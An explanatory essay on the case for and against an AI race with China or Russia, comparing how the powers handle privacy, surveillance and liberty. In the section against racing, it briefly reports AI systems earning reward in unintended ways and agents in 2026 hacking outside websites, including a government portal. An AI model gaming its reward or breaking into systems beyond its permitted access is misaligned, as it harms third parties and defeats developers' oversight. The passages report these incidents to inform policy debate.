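# The case against an AI race with China or Russia when views of privacy, security and liberty differ

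## What the argument says

Many American officials and the heads of several AI companies argue that democracies must build the most advanced artificial intelligence before China or Russia does. They point out that the governments in Beijing and Moscow differ from democracies on how far a state may watch, direct and silence its people, and that a government that led in AI might be able to impose its view on others. Critics accept that the values differ, but argue that a race is especially dangerous when each government dreads the other's values. They also argue that a race erodes the freedoms its supporters want to protect, and that agreement would be safer.

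In most versions of the argument, the race is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as able as the most competent humans across all cognitive fields. Superintelligence is AI far more able than any human. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used the term more loosely, preferring "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for advanced AI in general. Berkowitz (2026) reported that month, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The dialogue takes its name from this looser usage.

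Talk of an AI race goes back to at least 2017, when Vladimir Putin told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that whoever led in AI would be master of the world (Regnum, *Наш ценностный код. Путин дал указания по развитию ИИ в России*). The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title, and *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes its statement that victory for the United States and its allies is "imperative". On 13 September 2026, President Donald Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins" (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had urged the industry to slow down the day before. In November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Hürriyet Daily News, *US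 opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

### The case for racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject racing, but they set out the reasoning behind it with some care. On their definition, a country races to AGI when its decisions about advanced AI serve mainly to get there sooner than others. It therefore avoids rules and voluntary limits that would slow its own developers, and it tries to slow its rivals. The case for doing this rests on four premises:

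1. AGI is technically feasible, and soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
3. A nation's security and prosperity depend crucially on who holds that advantage.
4. Some rival is racing to AGI already, or is likely to.

Supporters conclude that their own country, in practice nearly always the United States, should race.

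The two camps disagree little about Premise 1. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts in which respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Many estimates have since shortened to within a decade.

Premise 2 needs more explaining, because a lead in software does not obviously give a state power over others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) traces the reasoning through the writings of people who accept it. They argue that once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research, the leader's systems will improve faster than a follower's, so even a small lead will widen. The leader can then use its systems to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, coordinated drone swarms,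 and missile defences good enough to cancel out a nuclear deterrent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on the subject reportedly found readers in US policy circles, thinks a lead of only months could plausibly be decisive.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching advanced AI first would give a country dominance. Dominance may depend instead on the size of the lead. If one imagines AI progress as a ladder, a country on rung 30 might overwhelm a country on rung 15 but not one on rung 29. Rivals can also close a gap by stealing the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), or keep it from opening by sabotaging data centres. These points don't depend on the countries' values and would apply just as well to a race between Canada and France.

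Values enter the argument at premise 3, where supporters of racing use them to decide which states are hostile and to explain why losing to one would be worse than an ordinary defeat, from which countries recover. The premise does not strictly need values, since a hostile state with power over all others would threaten American security whatever it thought about free speech. The fear that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find most often is that an authoritarian government would use its advantage to rule the world permanently, abolishing free elections and entrenching total control of the population. They quote the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which says that China sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop".

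The moral argument for winning the race depends almost entirely on values. A Brazilian, for example, has no particular reason to care about American self-interest. To persuade her that the United States *ought* to win, a supporter of the race has to show that a liberal democracy is much less likely than its rivals to abuse supreme power. That requires showing both that its values are better and that it would keep them once nobody could check it.

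The other side can use the same premise. In a speech in Moscow on 26 November 2026, Putin warned that a model trained on foreign values subtly instils those values in millions of people, and he described the supply of Russian training data as a matter of "the sovereignty of our thinking and our values", according to *IN BRIEF*, a digest of the speech by the Russian state news agency TASS. An official in Moscow or Beijing who believes this has the same reason to fear an American victory as an American has to fear a Chinese one. Choosing between these fears requires judging whose values are better, and each side will favour its own.

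Some supporters of racing take safety seriously. Aschenbrenner wants a large lead partly so that the United States can use some of that time for safety work at the critical moment. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China guarantees of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list two further arguments for racing. Researchers may need the most capable systems to learn how to make them safe, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. And if AGI would cure diseases and raise incomes, every year of delay would leave people without those benefits for longer.

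### The case against

Critics of racing make four separate claims, and they often run them together. A person can consistently accept one and reject the rest.

*A gap in values makes a race less safe.* The danger is loss of control, in which advanced AI acts on goals its makers did not intend and cannot stop it from pursuing. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour, and as Rendall and colleagues explain, capable systems often earn the reward in ways nobody wanted. Small versions of the problem already exist. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents. Finding and correcting such faults takes time, and developers have less of it in a race.

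Values matter because they affect how much risk each side will accept. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They suggest, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind a rival. This is an objection to premise 2, because AI that nobody controls gives nobody an advantage. It doesn't dispute premise 3 and even depends on it, because the more firmly each government believes that a rival's victory would be intolerable, the more risk it will take to prevent one.

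*Racing erodes liberty at home.* This claim challenges Premise 3, which compares a free winner with an unfree one. If a democracy has to give up its limits on secrecy, surveillance and concentrated power to win, the difference between the two outcomes shrinks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that democratic lawmaking is slow and needs openness, while a race rewards speed and secrecy. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower "internal dictators". Both papers argue from general principles here and offer little evidence from the conduct of actual governments, so they show only that the claim is plausible.

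*The belief in a race helps to create one.* This attacks premise 4. A government whose rival announces a race may decide that it has to race too, whatever it had planned before, and the announcement then looks like foresight. The evidence on whether China is racing to AGI is disputed, but even if a race has already begun, the belief in one could have helped to cause it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that they take no position on what a country should do if it were *certain* that its opponent would race no matter what, though they think no government is ever in that position.

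*States with different values can still make agreements.* During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The two states' values still differed, but an unauthorised launch on either side would have been a disaster for both. Rendall and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI, since no state has an interest in its rival losing control of a superintelligence. Such an agreement requires a shared fear and some form of verification, a way for each party to check that the others keep their word, but not a shared view of free speech. Someone who makes this claim can grant that AGI is near, that it would be decisive and that the wrong winner would be terrible. The claim challenges premise 4, so far as supporters treat the rival's course as fixed. It also challenges the step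 from the premises to the conclusion, because a country that fears a rival's victory has other ways to prevent it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang show that someone can accept some of these claims without accepting them all. They think a race could end in catastrophe, but their remedy relies on threats more than on trust. Each power would stand ready to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence.

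### Three things that people call a race

Many people reject premise 2. They expect AI to take over a large share of human work without giving any state the means to dominate the rest and without endangering human survival. Amadori and colleagues call this view the replacement doctrine. On this view, countries still compete over AI, but not for AGI and the power it might bring.

A race to AGI means developing AI with the main aim of reaching AGI before a rival, and treating limits on oneself as disadvantages. It ends when one side reaches AGI. Companies and governments also compete to sell AI and to use it across the economy, but that contest has no end point, and a country that falls behind can catch up later. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that this is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. Putin has moved from talking about the first contest to talking about the second. In the speech of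 November 2026, he said the situation had changed radically since his remark about the master of the world, and that even the latest generation of AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority. Regnum reports him saying that to lead, a country had to rebuild its management, production and economy around the technology. China's president, Xi Jinping, also speaks mostly of adoption. In July 2026 he urged countries to take up open-source AI, offered help to developing nations and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" could refer to either contest.

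Armed forces are also competing to build AI into weapons, intelligence and command, which does not require AGI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an adversary does. The danger is that commanders, pressed to act quickly, may come to rely on a machine's recommendation. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement from the talks includes this.

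An argument that works for one of these contests may fail for another. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has opposed limits on the use of copyrighted material, arguing that they would hurt the United States in the AGI race against China. This applies an argument about national survival to a rule about commerce. To justify it, OpenAI would have to show that the rule would delay AGI by enough to change who gets there first. The critics' arguments have the same weakness when applied to a different contest. The risk of losing control of a superintelligence is no reason for a hospital to put off software that reads X-rays. A promise to keep humans in charge of weapons doesn't stop either government from racing to AGI, and a limit on the training of the largest models would not affect most military drones.

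Surveillance is mainly an issue in the race to adopt AI. Governments can already watch their people with existing cameras and software, so an American victory in a race to AGI would come too late to prevent surveillance in China and would not by itself prevent it in the United States.

The same advanced chips can be used in all three contests, so export controls, which are legal limits on selling such goods abroad, can slow a rival in all three at once. The United States restricts China's access to high-end chips but licenses some sales, including Nvidia's H200 processors.

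### Privacy, security and liberty

Privacy is a person's control over what others may learn, keep and pass on about them. Security is protection from serious harm by criminals, foreign states or technology that goes wrong. Liberty is the freedom to speak, move, meet and worship without arbitrary interference, above all by the state.

Privacy and security can each mean more than one thing. Commercial privacy limits what companies may do with personal data, while privacy against the state limits what a government may collect, buy or demand, and a country can be strict about one and lax about the other. What people mean by national security depends on which harm they fear most. Trump says that winning the AI race would itself help deal with the risks of AI. A scholar of international relations, in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Frames Unregulated AI as a Way to Keep Ahead of China* (2026),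 answers that an unregulated American industry is a greater threat to the United States than a surge in Chinese capabilities.

Suppose a city puts face-recognition cameras at the gates of its metro. Within a day the police find a man wanted for a stabbing, which makes passengers safer. The cameras have also recorded where everyone else went, which takes away some of their privacy. If the police may keep the record and search it without asking a judge, a woman who had planned to travel to a demonstration may stay at home, and she is then less free even though nobody stopped her. Security can suffer too, because if a thief copies the face data, passengers cannot change their faces as they would a password. Most governments would want the man caught, but they disagree about who may search the record afterwards, for what purposes, and whether the woman can complain to anyone who can overrule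 the police.

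## How the four powers treat privacy, security and liberty

All four powers limit what companies may do with personal data, and on paper China's limits are stricter than those in US federal law. The four differ much more in what data officials may collect, who has to approve it, and what a person can do when officials break the rules.

| Power | Limits on companies | Limits on the state | Who can overrule officials |
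|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Laws for particular sectors and about twenty state laws, but no general federal law | Police need warrants for most searches; foreign intelligence and purchased data are wide exceptions | Courts, Congress and voters |
| European Union | One general law, the GDPR, with independent regulators | Tight rules for police; each member state controls its own intelligence services | National and European courts, parliaments and voters |
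| China | One general law, the PIPL | The PIPL binds state bodies loosely; everyone must assist the intelligence services | Higher officials, and courts under Communist Party leadership |
| Russia | One general law, plus a duty to store Russians' data in Russia | The security service connects directly to phone and internet networks | Russian courts, which seldom refuse it |

### What companies may do

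The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, lets a company use personal data only on one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract. A company needs a further justification to use face data that identifies someone. People can ask to see what a company holds on them and, in many cases, make it delete the data. Regulators independent of the government can impose fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

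China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) took effect in November 2021 and works in much the same way. A company needs consent or one of six other grounds to handle personal data, according to DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a Stanford University translation. The company may not turn away a customer who refuses consent unless it needs the data to provide the service. It must get separate consent for sensitive information, which includes face data, religious beliefs and records of a person's movements. Customers can also refuse a decision that seriously affects them if a machine alone made it.

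The Chinese authorities enforce these rules. In July 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan, then about $1.2 billion, for breaking the PIPL and two other laws. *Data Protected PRC*, a guide by the law firm Linklaters, still listed the PIPL as China's primary data protection law in June 2026. But the Cyberspace Administration, which protects people's data from companies, also censors the Chinese internet.

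The United States has no general federal privacy law. Congress has instead passed separate laws for medical records, credit reports, bank records and data about young children, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers. About twenty states have passed broader laws, beginning with California in 2018, and Illinois has required written consent for face scans since 2008. In states without a broad privacy law, shoppers have weaker legal privacy rights against retailers than shoppers in China do.

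Russia's Law on Personal Data dates from 2006 and also relies heavily on consent. Since September 2015 it has required companies to keep Russians' data in databases inside Russia, a rule known as data localisation, and Russia blocked LinkedIn in 2016 for not complying. Since May 2025, companies that repeatedly leak personal data have faced fines of up to 3% of annual revenue. China also has localisation rules. State bodies and operators of critical infrastructure must store data in China, and no company may give data stored there to a foreign court or police force without official approval.

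Data localisation keeps data away from foreign governments but within easy reach of the domestic one. Russians therefore gain some privacy from American spies but lose some to their own security service.

Governments also restrict what companies' AI systems may produce. China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites subversion, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, takes this to mean that AI must adopt the Communist Party's view of history and morality. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Under a test set out in technical guidance from 2024, a model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and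 no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer.

The same Measures that restrict what users can learn also protect their privacy, by prohibiting providers from collecting unnecessary information about them. The Measures do not cover systems that the public cannot use. A Chinese laboratory can therefore develop an uncensored model internally, and the rules do not directly obstruct AGI research.

The First Amendment would make such a rule very hard to impose on American companies, although a presidential order of July 2025 sets ideological conditions for models that federal agencies buy. EU law requires online platforms to deal with illegal content but doesn't prescribe a political doctrine. In Russia, anyone who publishes what the authorities consider knowingly false information about the armed forces, including text written by AI, risks up to 15 years in prison.

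### Reading people's messages

Governments read private messages in the name of national security, but they do not all mean the same thing by the term. Article 1 of China's National Security Law, in DigiChina's translation (2015), lists defending "the people's democratic dictatorship regime" among the law's purposes. If national security includes the survival of one party's rule, a peaceful campaign for free elections can be a threat to national security.

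Two years later, the National People's Congress (2017) passed the National Intelligence Law, which obliges every organisation and citizen to assist intelligence work in accordance with the law and to keep it secret. Anyone who obstructs this work can face up to 15 days' detention or criminal prosecution. The law also requires officers to respect human rights and stay within their powers, and it allows anyone to report or sue an agency that abuses those powers. But it does not require a court to approve a demand for help, and it sets out no procedure for a company to contest one. According to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*, the law makes clear that the intelligence agencies support Party rule.

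American companies have to assist their intelligence services as well. Normally, an agency that wants to intercept someone's messages for foreign intelligence must show the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court probable cause that the person is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008, removes that step for foreigners abroad. The court approves procedures once a year, and the agencies choose targets without a separate order for each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) gives an estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

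When an American emails one of those targets, the emails go into the database too, and the FBI can search it for that American's messages without a warrant. Critics say this gets around the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches. Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, argued against a warrant rule before Congress in January 2026, saying the government has already collected the information lawfully (KIOS, *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan*, 2026). In February 2025, a federal district court became the first to hold that such searches generally do need a warrant. The case was then appealed (Congressional Research Service, *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement*).

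The critics' fears have some basis. A 2024 court order found that FBI officials had repeatedly broken their own rules in searches connected with the 2020 racial justice protests and the 2021 attack on the Capitol, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30* (2026). The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, according to *Section 702 By the Numbers* (2026), a government fact sheet. The 2025 figure was still about a third higher than the 2024 figure, and both may be too low. *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, a critical commentary from Homeland Security Newswire, cites press reports of an unpublished ruling in which the surveillance court criticised agencies for using filters to pull up Americans' messages without logging the searches.

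The dispute over warrants prevented Congress from renewing Section 702 in 2026. In April, about 20 House Republicans joined most Democrats to block the 18-month renewal that Trump wanted. Congress passed two short extensions, the second of which moved the expiry date from 30 April to 12 June (U.S. Congress, 2026), and then let the law lapse. Collection continued because the court had approved new procedures in March, and existing approvals remain valid until their own expiry dates even if the law lapses first. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigns for a warrant rule, says the March approval expires in March 2027.

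The government says that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on information from Section 702. Glenn Gerstell, another former general counsel of the National Security Agency, told Michigan Public (2026) that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought it irresponsible to accept any risk that Congress could avoid. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that senior Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to restore the law before their party took control of both chambers in January. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, was holding out for major reforms. Congress had not settled the question by early December.

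Russia gives its security service more direct access to communications. Under the System for Operative Investigative Activities (SORM, from its Russian initials), phone and internet companies must install equipment that connects their networks to the Federal Security Service (FSB). An FSB officer needs a court order to intercept someone's messages but does not have to show it to the company, which cannot see whose messages the FSB is taking. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Zakharov v. Russia* (2015) that a system like this is particularly prone to abuse. In 2016 Russia passed a law requiring phone companies to store the content of calls and messages for up to six months, and records of who contacted whom for three years.

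An American company that receives a Section 702 order can at least challenge it before the surveillance court, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this right remained after the lapse. The court can also punish a company that refuses to comply.

The EU has no common rule for intelligence services, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. But two courts limit what those states can do. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that governments may not routinely make telecom companies keep records of everyone's communications, though it allowed this for limited periods during a serious threat to national security. The European Court of Human Rights, which is separate from the EU, accepted in 2021 that states may intercept messages in bulk if an independent body authorises the operation and it is supervised throughout.

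### Buying data

US agencies can buy some information that they would otherwise need a warrant to demand. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of a person's location history from a phone company. But many phone apps also collect location data, which companies called data brokers buy and resell. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden's office in January 2021 that it bought such data and did not interpret *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant to do so.

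Weak commercial privacy also weakens privacy against the state. A company that may sell records of a person's movements to advertisers can usually sell them to the police too. The US House of Representatives voted 219 to 199 in April 2024 to stop agencies from buying such data, but the bill did not pass the Senate. In November 2026 more than two dozen groups again asked Congress to close what they call the data broker loophole. They argued, in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, that AI makes it cheaper than ever to compile such data and work out people's habits, associations and beliefs.

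Since June 2024, federal law has barred data brokers from selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, but they may still sell much of it to the FBI.

### Cameras that recognise faces

The metro cameras described earlier exist in Moscow, which began connecting cameras to face-recognition software in 2017 and has since installed more than 200,000, including many in the metro. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a protester facing prison. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified Glukhin from them and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for not notifying the authorities of a one-person demonstration.

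Glukhin believed that the police had used face recognition twice, first to identify him and then to find him. He had trouble proving it because Russian law did not require them to record its use. The European Court of Human Rights concluded that they had used it, based on how quickly they had found him and the fact that the government had not denied it. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (July 2023), the judges ruled unanimously that Russia had violated his rights to private life and free expression. He had endangered nobody, and they held that using such an intrusive technology against a peaceful protester was incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

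The court awarded him €9,800 in damages, but by then Russia had left the European Convention on Human Rights. The court could still judge events from before September 2022, but a Russian law of June 2022 bars the enforcement of judgments that became final after 15 March 2022. A Russian whom the cameras identify at a protest today cannot bring a case before the court.

EU law would treat the two passengers in the metro example differently. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places, except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in serious crimes, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. A judge or an independent authority has to approve each use, within 24 hours if the police act in an emergency. Police could therefore search for the man wanted for a serious stabbing, but not for the woman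 on her way to a peaceful demonstration.

The ban covers only live identification, so police may still search recorded footage under looser rules. The AI Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In March 2025, Hungary's parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended anyway. Whether the AI Act forbids this use of face recognition may depend on how quickly the police process the pictures.

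China's privacy law also has a rule on public cameras. The National People's Congress's English text of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) allows them in public places "only when it is necessary for the purpose of maintaining public security", and requires prominent signs. Nobody may use the images for anything else without separate consent. This stops a shopping centre from selling images of its customers' faces to advertisers without their consent, but puts little restraint on the police, whose job is public security. The law requires state bodies to collect no more than their legal duties require, but lets them keep the collection secret if telling people would interfere with those duties.

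The United States has no federal law on police use of face recognition. Some states and cities restrict it, and San Francisco banned its police from using it in 2019.

### Xinjiang

Chinese surveillance has gone furthest in Xinjiang, the western region that is home to most of the country's Uyghurs, a mainly Muslim people. In *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch examined a police phone app that fed a regional database, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. The app prompted officers to record details such as a person's blood type, and to investigate people who used too much electricity, avoided their neighbours or had WhatsApp on their phones. The platform combined these reports with data from checkpoints and cameras to pick out people for questioning, some of whom the authorities sent to political education camps.

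The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Beijing rejects this, saying that it was fighting terrorism after a series of deadly attacks and that the camps were vocational training centres. The app predates the PIPL. That law treats biometric data and religious belief as sensitive, but no Chinese court is known to have used it to restrain the police in Xinjiang. Foreign researchers and reporters cannot work freely there, and as a result much less is known about how the platform operates in 2026.

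### What people say about being watched

Governments' policies may not reflect what their people want. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 6,633 internet users in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. About two-thirds of the Chinese respondents accepted face-recognition technology in general, compared with roughly half of the British and Americans and fewer than two-fifths of the Germans. The survey did not include Russia. Its samples resembled each country's online population, so the results are less informative about older and rural Chinese people.

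*Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* (Shen and Kessler, 2024) cites other surveys that seem to show the same thing. The consultancy Edelman found in 2022 that 91% of Chinese respondents trusted their government, compared with 37% of Americans. When the Australian Strategic Policy Institute asked Chinese people about cameras in their community, 39% supported the existing number and 38% wanted more. In a survey of Chinese consumers, only 19% were unwilling to give personal information for better personalised services. Shen and Kessler attribute such answers partly to deep-seated collectivism.

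Those questions measure different things. The consumer survey covers commercial privacy, not privacy from the state. Americans' laws also don't reflect their survey answers. In a 2015 survey that Shen and Kessler cite, over 90% of Americans said it was important to control who could get information about them.

Censorship makes the Chinese answers hard to interpret, partly because people may be afraid to answer honestly. Researchers can test for this with a list experiment. They randomly split respondents into two groups and show one a list of harmless statements. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support the Communist Party". Each person reports only the number of statements they agree with, so nobody reveals a view on the sensitive one. The difference between the two groups' averages gives the share who agree with it.

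Carter, Carter and Schick found in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024) that about 90% of respondents expressed support for the Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in list experiments. Fear does not always distort answers that much. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues used the same method in Russia in early 2015 for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (2017) and found about 80% support for Putin, within ten percentage points of the direct answers. Russia has punished dissent more harshly since 2022, so that result may no longer hold.

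Sincere approval can also depend on censorship, and a list experiment cannot correct for what people have had no chance to learn. In *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022) ran an experiment with 750 Chinese students on social credit, a set of government schemes for rating people's and companies' conduct. Students who read that the authorities could use it for repression supported it significantly less, while telling students that it helped keep order did not raise their support.

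The surveys are weak evidence that Beijing's policy is the free choice of the Chinese people. They also don't show that most Chinese people secretly hold American views. Even the lower estimates put support for the Party at half of respondents or more, and some of its supporters may well want more surveillance cameras.

### Two simplifications

China has a privacy law, the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), though some supporters of a race speak as if it did not. Chinese regulators have imposed fines of a size that few American companies have ever faced, and an official who believes that Chinese developers can use any data they like will misjudge the competition. The danger is that the PIPL has no way to stop the state. If a state body breaks the law, Article 68 leaves it to a higher body or the data regulator to order a correction.

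The American and Chinese systems are not equivalent, but they have more in common than many Americans would like. Both governments compel companies to help their intelligence services and keep much of the process secret. The civil-society letter of November 2026 says that officials have abused Section 702 to spy on protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The two systems would look uncomfortably alike if we compared only what each government is able to collect.

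They differ in how far others can check the government afterwards. America's surveillance court criticised the unlogged searches, and reporters found out about its unpublished ruling. Members of the president's party then helped to block the renewal he wanted, and voters gave control of Congress to the opposition. These checks are slow and unreliable, since the ruling is still secret and Congress may yet renew the law unchanged. But in China no opposition party can win control of the legislature, and a newspaper that published a secret ruling about surveillance would risk closure. Chinese people can sue officials and sometimes win, but judges are not independent of the Party. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then head of China's supreme court, told judges to resist the "erroneous" Western idea of judicial independence.

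In Russia, Glukhin had to go to an international court to win, and that route has since closed. Hungary's law on face recognition shows that a government inside the EU can also use the technology against peaceful assembly, though it has to answer to EU courts and to voters.

This supports part of the moral case for racing, since a government that courts and voters can restrain is less likely to abuse a powerful technology for long. It does not show that the restraints would survive a decisive strategic advantage. American restraints also protect Americans much better than foreigners. A Brazilian cannot vote in American elections, and the warrant rule that reformers want would cover only searches for Americans' messages. US agencies could still target her and read her email without a judge reviewing her case.

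## What an authoritarian lead would mean for liberty

Every dictatorship so far has depended on people who could stop obeying it. Supporters of racing fear that advanced AI would end that dependence. A government that no longer needed soldiers, police officers and informers could repress its own people indefinitely, and if it also led the world in AI, it might do the same to everyone else.

### Two arguments for a democratic lead

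Aschenbrenner makes this case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a June 2024 essay. He starts with the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition routed one of the world's largest armies and lost only a few hundred soldiers. He puts the coalition's technological lead at perhaps 20 or 30 years. He thinks superintelligence could open a gap of that size within a few years.

Aschenbrenner fears lasting dictatorship as well as conquest. Past dictators died, fell to coups or faced crowds that their own troops would not shoot at. A dictator with superintelligence could police the country with robots. 80eight's *What the future looks like with AI* quotes a passage in which "dictator-loyal AIs" could also check every citizen for dissent. Machines that obeyed one leader would never join a coup, so his rule might last indefinitely. In an interview quoted in Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*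 (2026), Aschenbrenner says the stakes include "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives" (the Chinese Communist Party).

Aschenbrenner says he supports democracy because he does not know which values are right, and a free society can keep arguing about them and correct its mistakes. That gives a Brazilian a better reason to hope for an American victory than a claim that American values are superior, because she may want the argument to stay open even if she rejects that claim. But she also has to believe that the United States would keep it open for Brazilians.

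In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and deny chips and chip-making machines to its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported its strategy. As more countries joined, its worst adversaries would become isolated and eventually find it better to take the same deal and stop competing. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

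He sees no strong reason to think AI by itself will spread freedom or favour democracy, and notes that autocrats already use propaganda and surveillance. But if democracies controlled the best systems, they could offer people abroad information and AI services that dictators could not block.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes four tools that could entrench an autocracy: swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance that can interpret all electronic communication, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the worst threat because China combines strong AI companies, autocratic rule and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies that are competitive in AI second.

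Amodei also responds to people who think the danger is exaggerated. He is not sure nuclear weapons would deter an AI-armed conqueror, since AI might find hidden submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches. Defences against drones and cyberattacks might keep pace, but he thinks only a country with comparably powerful AI could build them. Even if several powers balanced one another, each could repress its own population, as the three empires do in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

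The case for racing is also weaker if AI can entrench a regime that has no lead over anyone, because an American victory would then not by itself help the people of China. Amodei thinks that a dominant coalition could "contain them and limit their AI totalitarian abuses", but he does not explain how it would limit abuses inside a nuclear-armed state. The free flow of information might limit some of them. Stronger measures start to look like the coercion that supporters of racing attribute to the other side.

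Amodei's company sells AI, so it stands to gain from a policy of building AI quickly. The physicist Max Tegmark notes in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that tobacco and oil companies have also produced inventive arguments against regulation. But this motive doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, and he asks for regulation of his own industry and for new legal limits on what the US government may do with AI.

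### Doing without soldiers and informers

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and well over 170,000 informers, in a country of 16 million, but they couldn't save the government. On 9 October 1989, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces stood aside. Two years later in Moscow, elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed.

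A dictator needs the obedience of both the public and his own insiders, and insiders have brought down more dictators. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Face-recognition cameras help a ruler mainly against crowds. To be safe from his own generals, he would need machines that could replace the army, or surveillance good enough to catch plotters who know how it works.

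No government has such an army yet, but researchers can measure whether existing AI helps a regime deal with protest. The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman did this for China in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They took 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports, and matched them with almost three million government purchasing contracts. In the quarter after unrest broke out, local authorities bought significantly more face-recognition AI, and more high-resolution cameras to go with it.

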